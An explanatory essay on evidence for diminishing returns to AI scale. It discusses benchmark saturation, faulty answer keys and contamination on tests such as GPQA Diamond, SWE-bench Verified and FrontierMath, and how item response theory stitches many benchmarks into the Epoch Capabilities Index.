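# Benchmark saturation and stitched capability indices as evidence on returns to AI scale

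## What would diminishing returns to AI scale look like?

Returns to AI scale are the gains in capability from training AI models with more computing power. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model solves. For example, MMLU, from 2020, is a set of exam questions at high-school and college level, and MATH, from 2021, is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

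A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. These numbers are very large and tend to grow by multiplication, so people in the field compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and a tripling is about half an order of magnitude.

Scores on single benchmarks tend to rise quickly and then flatten, which some observers take as a sign that larger training runs are producing smaller improvements. This inference depends on the definition of improvement, and on whether scores flatten because the models are improving more slowly or because the test can no longer measure their improvement.

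### Counting orders of magnitude

This question matters because a popular way of forecasting AI assumes that returns to scale won't diminish. The forecaster counts the orders of magnitude between past models, compares how good the models were, and estimates how many more orders of magnitude are coming. The best-known example is *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The chapter starts from estimates of the compute used to train three OpenAI language models. GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 (2020) about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 (2023) between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. That is an increase of three and a half to four orders of magnitude in four years.

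Aschenbrenner credits better training methods with another one to two orders of magnitude over the same period. He combines the two as "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress. A further category, "unhobbling", covers gains from changes such as giving a finished model tools or letting it reason step by step.

Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027, training compute would grow by another two to three orders of magnitude and better algorithms would add the equivalent of one to three more, raising effective compute roughly 100,000 times. An increase of about that size had led from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-schooler, so he expected another equally large jump in capability.

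The inference depends on each tenfold increase producing a similar gain, and Aschenbrenner says so explicitly, resting the projection on "consistent improvements for every OOM of effective compute" (OOM is short for order of magnitude). If the first five orders of magnitude each added 10 points on some scale of capability and the pattern holds, the next five will add another 50. But if each tenfold increase adds a fifth less than the one before it, starting from 10 points, the first five add about 34 points in total and the next five add only about 11. A forecaster who assumed constant gains would be badly wrong in the second case, even after counting the orders of magnitude correctly.

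The comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner admits is highly imperfect, also has no units, so nobody can tell from it whether the step from preschooler to high-schooler equals the step from high-schooler to whatever comes next. Checking whether gains per tenfold increase are holding steady requires a numerical measure of capability that stays meaningful over many orders of magnitude.

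### Three claims under one name

People who say that AI scaling has diminishing returns may mean any of the following:

- Each extra FLOP adds less capability than the one before.
- Each tenfold increase in training compute adds less than the previous tenfold increase did.
- The best models improve less each year than they used to.

These are different claims, and one can be true while another is false. The simplest law that separates them is logarithmic:

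C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, the logarithm is to base 10, k is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is a constant that sets where the scale starts. In this example, k is 10 and b is chosen so that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 100.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Capability | Extra FLOP for the last 10 points | Points per extra 10²⁴ FLOP |
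|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | – | – |
| 10²⁵ | 110 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 120 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 0.11 |
| 10²⁷ | 130 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 0.011 |

The step from 110 to 120 takes ten times as much compute as the step from 100 to 110, and the next step takes ten times as much again. Returns per FLOP therefore fall tenfold with each step, but returns per order of magnitude stay at 10 points in every row. The slope of C against F is k/(F ln 10), which shrinks as F grows, while the slope of C against log₁₀ F is constant at k.

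The yearly rate also depends on how fast developers add compute, which the law leaves out. If they quadruple it every year, which is 0.6 of an order of magnitude, capability in this example rises by 6 points a year. If money or electricity runs short and they can only double it, capability rises by 3 points a year, and a chart of progress over time shows a marked slowdown even though k is still 10. If k instead falls to 8 while compute starts growing tenfold a year, the chart shows progress speeding up to 8 points a year, even though each tenfold increase in compute now adds less capability than before.

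Optimists and pessimists about AI often describe the same curve. In an account of rapid progress, *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had described the same relationship a month earlier in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), from the research group Forethought, and found it discouraging. Ord points out that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the last, and that people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources in any other walk of life. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain is usually considered not to scale. Ord calls AI's progress over time impressive but criticizes its progress per unit of resources.

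The two complaints are easy to confuse. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) writes of sharp diminishing returns and argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but disputes the idea that AI systems improving themselves will set off a runaway explosion. The logarithmic law with k held constant predicts that a steady pace will require exponentially growing resources. That makes progress increasingly expensive, but anyone who counts resources in orders of magnitude has already assumed it.

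Even when returns are measured per tenfold increase in compute, the same data can show them falling or rising, depending on the unit of performance. Ord's Forethought essay uses OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, which tracked test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute, so each tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.65, from 6 to 5.35, and the second lowers it by 0.58, to 4.77. But Ord also defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, and on that measure each gain is about 12% larger than the one before.

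### Arguments about a wall

People who argue publicly about AI progress seldom say which of these claims they are disputing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and returned to the argument in Fortune (2025). Marcus wrote that the scaling laws had seemed to hold for a while, but that he had always known this could not last forever. One of his original objections was that the measures that had improved with scale were the wrong ones, which is a complaint about benchmarks as much as about returns.

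The industry's best-known answer is Altman's November 2024 post, "There is no wall," on which he did not elaborate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* In the same article, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that anyone who eyeballs the rate at which capabilities are rising would expect human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. His argument is about gain per year, so it does not rule out the possibility that each tenfold increase in scale was yielding less and that companies were making up the difference by spending faster.

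A newer version of the dispute has the same gap. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. An article by Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, covered the project's November 2026 report under the headline that scaling is "running out of road". According to Constantin, the panel holds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much. But the panel also describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented in its twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) lists in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

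Expensive compute slows progress along the curve of capability against compute but doesn't change the curve. A shortage of data is more serious because it could flatten the curve. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this risk in Situational Awareness. Developers can train on the same text several times, but he cites academic work in which the benefit fell to almost nothing after about 16 passes. Extra compute spent on such repeats would improve capability less with each tenfold increase. He writes that progress would plateau without some new approach, though he expected developers to find one.

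Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, are hard to reconcile with claims that progress has hit a wall. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. But this is again a rate per year, so the AI100 panel could accept it and still be right that data and compute are running short.

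### Two readings of a flat score

Much of the apparent evidence for a slowdown comes from percentage scores. Because these scores can't exceed 100%, the gains from each tenfold increase in computing must eventually shrink, however good the models become. A report from CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, gives an example of "sharply diminishing returns" in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written computer programs from about 65% to about 75%. Returns per dollar fell, but this example can't show whether returns per tenfold increase fell, because there is no earlier increase to compare it with. At ten points per tenfold increase, the pass rate would reach about 95% after two more increases, and a third would have to push it above 100%.

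Scores may flatten near the top of a benchmark because progress has slowed and newer models are hardly more capable than older ones. They may also flatten because newer models are considerably more capable but the test has almost no questions left that could show it. Epoch AI points out that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, just as a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. A benchmark can rank models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle, and models now pass through that range too quickly for any single test to show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

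The explanations part ways when researchers give the same models a harder test. Imagine three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, and these invented scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Harder test, if progress has really slowed | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| Harder test, if the old test had run out of questions | 10% | 30% | 60% |

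When models score close together near the top of an old benchmark, testing the same models on a harder one helps show whether progress has slowed. If it has, their scores will still be close together, despite plenty of room for higher ones. The scores will spread out if the old benchmark was just too easy to separate the models. The earlier models need scores on the new benchmark too, because the latest model's score alone doesn't show how far ahead of them it is.

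The history of benchmarks offers some support for the test-ceiling reading, at least up to 2024. When MATH appeared, the best models solved about 5% of its problems, and its creators judged that solving the rest simply by making models bigger would be impractical. Within about a year the best score was 50%, and by mid-2024, as Situational Awareness recounts, it was over 90%, which left little room for further gains. MMLU was also nearly saturated, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scoring around 90%. But Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of the same generation, scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of science questions on which specialists with relevant doctorates scored about 80%. This left room for improvement that a chart of MMLU alone would not have shown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that progress in 2025 was outrunning the evaluations meant to measure it,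 though it also notes growing doubts about how reliable those evaluations are.

A harder test can still fail to separate models. If it is so hard that three models all score 1%, they are as impossible to rank as if they had all scored 99%. It may also be harder on only some kinds of task. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration on several of its measures may not extend to tasks whose answers are difficult to check, since developers can most easily train models on problems where a computer can verify the result, such as those in programming and mathematics. Models' scores might then spread out on a new mathematics benchmark but stay close together on other kinds of work.

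Models can gain less from each tenfold increase in training compute at the same time as a benchmark saturates. A harder test would then still separate the models, but by less than a similar test separated their predecessors. Detecting that difference requires a second benchmark, a common scale for the old and new scores, and the training compute of each model.

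## Why do scores on a single benchmark level off?

Equal improvements in a model don't produce equal improvements in its benchmark score. The score moves fastest when the model can solve about half the tasks, and it slows down as unsolved tasks run out. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, makes this exact:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability in points on the index, where OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the score rises with capability near that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores of many models on many tests. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If C equals D, x is zero and the score is 50%. As C rises further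 above D, the score approaches 100% without reaching it.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI gives the expected scores in the first three rows below, and the rest of the scores follow from the formula.

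| Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 155 | 88% | 68% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |

Each row adds five points of capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 145 to 150 raises the score by about 24 percentage points, but going from 160 to 165 raises it by less than 3. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI column would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, although capability rose by the same amount each time.

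The score rises with capability at a rate of α × score × (1 − score). On ARC-AGI, one more point of capability therefore adds about 5 percentage points when the score is 50%, 2 when it is 90%, and 0.4 when it is 98%.

WeirdML's scores rise more slowly than ARC-AGI's but keep rising for longer. On any benchmark that follows the formula, a score goes from 20% to 80% as α(C − D) rises from −ln 4 to +ln 4, which takes 2.77/α points of capability. That is about 13 points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on the index. At that pace, they would go from 20% to 80% in just under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

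According to Epoch AI, how steeply scores rise on a benchmark depends on how widely its problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, so scores rise quickly and then level off. Scores take longer to level off when the problems range from easy to very hard.

### Floors, faulty questions and leftovers

The formula assumes that a model with no ability scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, but many benchmarks have a narrower range. GPQA Diamond consists of the hardest 198 questions of the GPQA science test. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes.

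Tests without multiple-choice options also have a floor, where weak models all score about the same. In Epoch AI's data, models between about 127 and 134 on the index all scored between 0% and 2% on the original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Faulty questions can keep even the best models' scores below 100%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al., 2025) sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. In an example of a grading error from Stanford AI Lab, the right answer is "$4.00" but the grading program accepts only "4". If 5% of the questions have faults that make the grader reject correct answers, a model that always answers correctly will score 95%.

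A published error rate may not apply to the whole benchmark. Stanford HAI reports an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and credits Truong and colleagues, but its chart labels this number as precision among 50 questions. Truong and colleagues use a statistical method to pick 50 suspicious questions per benchmark for experts to check, so 42% means that about 21 of those 50 were bad. The share in the whole test could be far lower.

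Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily remove the old ceiling on scores, because faults can also pass from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and M., 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and traced some wrong labels to the older datasets they were copied from. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found that errors in MMLU had carried over to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

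Some tasks have no single right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a limit set by how far the prompt determines the answer. The quality of a short story, for example, depends partly on the reader, whereas a proof is either valid or not. Comparing benchmarks by type, Majumdar found that the saturated mathematics tests all had top scores near 100%, while most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum and all but one of them were highly saturated. This fits the theory, but it doesn't rule out that models are simply worse at writing.

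Scores may also level off for a while because a benchmark has a few tasks that are much harder than the rest. For example, a benchmark might have 90 tasks with a difficulty of 130 and ten with a difficulty of 170. If a model's chance of solving each one follows the curve above with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 150 would score about 89%, and a model at 160 would score about 91%. Scores would then rise faster, to 95% at 170 and 99% at 180. The plateau around 90% comes entirely from the gap in difficulty between the two groups of tasks.

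Contamination can inflate scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. It may even earn marks on questions whose answer key is wrong, because it has memorised the same wrong answer. Contamination can therefore raise scores early and leave later, better models little room to improve, so that progress appears to jump and then stall.

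### Undoing the curve

Since the curve has a known shape, an analyst might try to remove it. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

where s is the score. The logarithm in this expression is the logit of the score. On a chart of logits, equal steps in capability should appear as equal steps all the way up.

But the correction fails if the test has even a few bad answer keys. Suppose that 5% of the questions in a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty have wrong keys, and that models always lose the marks for them. An analyst who doesn't know about the errors would get these results:

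| True capability | Recorded score | Capability inferred from the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 23% | 139.7 |
| 145 | 46% | 144.5 |
| 150 | 69% | 149.2 |
| 155 | 84% | 153.2 |
| 160 | 91% | 156.3 |
| 165 | 93% | 158.1 |

The transform was supposed to remove a false slowdown, but it leaves another one. The models improve by 5 points at every step, yet the analyst measures the last improvement as only 1.8. No model will appear to pass 159.4, however capable it is, because that capability corresponds to a score of 95%.

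Replacing 1 − s with 0.95 − s would fix this only if the analyst knew the ceiling very precisely. An analyst who put the ceiling at 94% would measure the last step as 8.8 points and conclude that progress was speeding up. Scores within a few points of the ceiling are therefore nearly useless for judging whether gains are growing or shrinking.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that most benchmarks saturate too quickly to be useful for studying long-run trends.

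*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) systematically examines 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. The paper draws candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, and keeps those with clear scoring rules and up-to-date results. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, and is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart.

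By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

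The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index works. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few very large datasets from dominating the results. This makes the expected error so large that a 500-question test would count as highly saturated if the top five models scored between 50% and 58%, even though the best model would still miss 42% of the marks. When they changed this setting, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, of the five the study uses.

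The paper acknowledges part of this problem and uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling. The index is also hard to use as evidence about progress because it compares rival models at a single moment. If five companies improve rapidly and keep pace with one another, their models will stay close together and the index will stay high.

Results on individual tests suggest that they don't stay useful for long. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, has ten options per question to make it harder than MMLU. By early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2% on it, according to Stanford HAI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions to replace tests like MMLU, and the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in a year.

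### GPQA Diamond

When GPQA came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions, 14 points better than guessing. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% in 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 94.4% in March 2026, according to developers' own results collected on There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* page. As of September 1, 2026, the highest score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released in February. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

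For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, experts reviewed all 198 questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed so strongly with the original authors. If models can't get credit for those seven, the highest possible score is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. A model that scores 95.45% has 189 right, so it could gain only two more.

Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, reports that Epoch AI once estimated that about 8% of the questions might be invalid, which would suggest a ceiling near 92%. Models have since scored higher than that. Either the estimate was too high or models are matching some of the incorrect answers in the answer key, through luck, memory or guessing what the question's author had in mind. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered the test "clearly saturated" (*RIP Classic Reasoning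 Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026).

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) estimates returns to compute by comparing models' GPQA Diamond scores with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did no better than guessing. Above it, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the increase was about 17 points, with much more noise.

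Denain warns that newer models did better than older ones with the same compute. Since large training runs also tend to be recent, better training methods may account for some of the 12 points. Denain also warns that the data leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

Even if all 12 points came from compute, scores couldn't keep rising at that rate. A straight line starting from 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 97% after six tenfold increases in compute, which is above the likely ceiling. A model at 95.45% can gain at most about one point from the next tenfold increase, however much its capabilities improve.

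On a logistic curve, gains shrink as the score approaches its ceiling. Suppose capability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and scores run from a floor of 25% to a ceiling of 96.5%. The score then rises fastest halfway between them, at about 61%. If it gains 12 points per tenfold increase there, the rate falls to about 4 points by the time the score reaches 90% and to about 1 point at 95%. Extrapolating the 12-point rate would eventually predict scores above the ceiling. A forecaster who saw the rate fall to 1 point might wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped working, even though each tenfold increase in compute still added as much capability as before.

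### SWE-bench Verified

In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must change the code of a public Python project to resolve a bug report or feature request. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each task in this set before releasing it in August 2024.

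In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused this slow progress. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct fixes failed. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

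That is about 82 bad tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model can't pass any of them honestly, the ceiling is about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so it could have missed faults elsewhere. OpenAI had screened the tasks carefully when it built the set, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had still estimated an error rate of 5–10% before the audit. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

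OpenAI also found that some models had been trained on the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task didn't clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's later release notes. When researchers used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three reproduced task descriptions or official fixes word for word in some cases. This makes both the plateau and any later rise above it hard to interpret, because a score above 84% could mean that a model had memorized more of the answers.

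Testing conditions can also affect scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, software environment and text limits that it gives models on this benchmark, and the models scored significantly higher. A chart that mixed results from before and after the upgrade would make its effect look like a gain in model capability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

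On either count, 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole benchmark by the lower count. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Faulty tasks don't always lower scores, so subtracting the error rate from 100% gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are original, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. A typical one would take a specialist several hours. Tiers 1–3 form the main set, and a smaller Tier 4 contains harder, research-level problems. In Epoch AI's results for the original version of the main set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 1%, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored 9%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 27%.

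In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, it released a second version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

In the main set, the errors affected 128 of the original 300 problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the highest possible score would have been about 57%. Some of the errors were probably less harmful, but scores on the old version would still have levelled off far below 100%. A plateau around 60% in 2026 would have looked like strong evidence that AI had stopped improving at advanced mathematics.

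Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models' rankings were similar on the corrected version but all scores were higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts. Subtracting GPT-5's 27% from these scores would overstate the models' improvement, because part of the difference comes from correcting the test.

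OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, which has only 43 problems, so the model missed one. A much better model could solve at most one more problem. Epoch AI has since introduced a successor of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026.

### Signs of a real slowdown

If models were improving more slowly, their gains would shrink in the middle of a benchmark's range as well as at the top. Scores might rise from 40% to 48% and then only to 51%, for example. The logistic curve can't explain that slowdown, because it is steepest at 50%. Scores on several benchmarks would also level off at the same time, but at different percentages. If the best models stayed at a capability of 155, ARC-AGI scores would stop at 88% and WeirdML scores at 68%. Test ceilings normally stop scores at different times, because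 some benchmarks are harder than others.

Comparing the same models on two tests can help show whether a ceiling is limiting their scores. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for a high-school mathematics competition. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scored 84% on it in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 91% in August, both at their high reasoning setting. On the original FrontierMath, which is harder, the same two models scored 10% and 27%, a gain of 17 points rather than 7. Scores on OTIS Mock AIME were already too close to 100% to show such a large difference between the models.

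The tasks that models still fail also help show whether progress has really slowed. If it has, many of them should be clearly worded tasks with correct answers that human experts could solve. The SWE-bench Verified audit found serious faults in about 60% of the tasks it examined. The failures on the other 40% deserve attention from anyone looking for a limit to what models can do.

Finding suitable tests is getting harder. Epoch AI suggested in May 2026 that models could still improve on tasks that involve images, take a long time, are difficult to grade or go beyond what human experts can do. In one such test, its staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October models had become much better at spotting mistakes in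 furniture assembly. Optimisation problems may last longer as tests, since a faster program or a better-trained model can always earn a higher score.

A stall that passed all these checks would show falling returns to compute only if the newer models had used much more compute.

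## How are many benchmarks stitched into one scale?

Long before AI researchers faced the problem, examiners had to compare people who had sat different tests. Suppose two groups of pupils sit different exam papers, and a typical pupil in each group gets half the questions right. The marks don't show which group is stronger, because one paper may have been harder. Examiners can find out by adding the same set of questions to both papers. If a typical pupil's chance of answering a shared question correctly is 50% in the first group and 73% in the second, the second group is stronger, so the rest of its paper must have been harder.

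Item response theory (IRT) turns this reasoning into a calculation. It is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Educational testers developed it, as Epoch AI explains, to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give a standard version, which applies the ECI's logistic curve to a single question instead of a whole benchmark:

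p = σ(α(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is the question's slope. A simpler version fixes α at 1 for every question. In that version, the second group of pupils is one unit ahead of the first, since σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is 73%. The other questions on the second group's paper are also one unit harder.

AI benchmarks seldom share questions, so stitching relies on the many models that have been tested on several benchmarks. Each of these models links the benchmarks it was tested on.

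### Linking two tests

Suppose that three models get these invented scores on two benchmarks that both have a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | 98% | 50% |

We can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. Model A scored 50% on it, so A's capability is also 0. Model B scored 88%, and the logit of 0.88 is about 2, so B's capability is about 2. B scored only 12% on the hard test, a logit of about −2, so that test's difficulty is about 2 units above B's capability, or 4. Model C scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also about 4. C's 98% on the easy test is consistent with this, since the logit of 0.98 is 3.9.

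The three models are therefore evenly spaced, at 0, 2 and 4. A chart of the easy test alone would show a gain of 38 percentage points and then a gain of 10, as if progress had slowed sharply. The hard test alone would make progress seem to speed up. Model A didn't take it, but the formula predicts a score of about 2%, so the gains would be 10 points and then 38.

Model C also took both tests, but B links them better because its score on the easy test gives a more stable estimate of its capability. One point more or less on that test would have moved B's estimate by only 0.1. C scored 98%, and its estimate from that test would have been 3.5 with a score of 97% and 4.6 with a score of 99%.

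That weakness becomes serious when the slopes are unknown, as they are with real benchmarks. If an analyst knows the slope of the easy test but has to estimate the slope of the hard one, C's 50% on the hard test still means that C's capability equals the test's difficulty, but the analyst can no longer work out that difficulty from B's 12%. B could be slightly below a test with a steep slope or far below one with a shallow slope. The analyst then has to estimate the distance from B to C entirely from C's score on the easy test. With a score of 97%, the second step is shorter than the first and progress seems to have slowed, but with 99%, the second step is longer and progress seems to have sped up.

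Saturated tests can still cause problems after stitching. If too few models link an old test to its successor, distances on the new part of the scale may depend on scores near the old test's ceiling. The analyst needs several models with middling scores on both tests, because these show how steeply scores on the harder test rise with capability.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues applied this approach in November 2025 to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The main analysis covers data from 2023 onwards, although many of the benchmarks are older, such as WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning.

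Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which don't always give every model the same tools and instructions. Where a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They left out systems that developers had heavily tuned for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised coding agents for SWE-bench Verified. These systems seldom have scores on other benchmarks, and one exceptional score could misrepresent their general capability.

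The researchers also dropped every model that had scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had estimates that looked much too high or too low.

The fit has to find a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. That makes 255 numbers, or 253 once the analyst has fixed the start and the unit of the scale, so there are about five scores for each unknown. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which amounts to predicting 50% for every model on every test. It then adjusts all the numbers together to make the following sum as small as possible:

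Σ (actual score − σ(α(C − D)))²

The sum covers all the scores. Ho and colleagues also use L2 regularization, a penalty that grows with the squares of the estimates and so discourages extreme values. Without such a penalty, a model that scored 100% on all its tests would have no finite capability estimate, because a higher estimate would always fit slightly better. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

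In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Each definition depends on the other, so the computer solves for capability and difficulty together, as in the example with two tests. Nobody has to decide in advance that FrontierMath is harder than MMLU, because this follows from the scores of models that link the two, directly or through other benchmarks.

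The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Ho and colleagues contrast this with some earlier composite measures, which assumed a relationship between performance and either compute or task length. An index that assumed larger training runs produce more capable models would be a poor tool for measuring how much more capable those models are.

The estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are among the least certain. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores came from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably makes these benchmarks look somewhat harder than they are. Later models can improve the estimates by scoring in the middle of the range.

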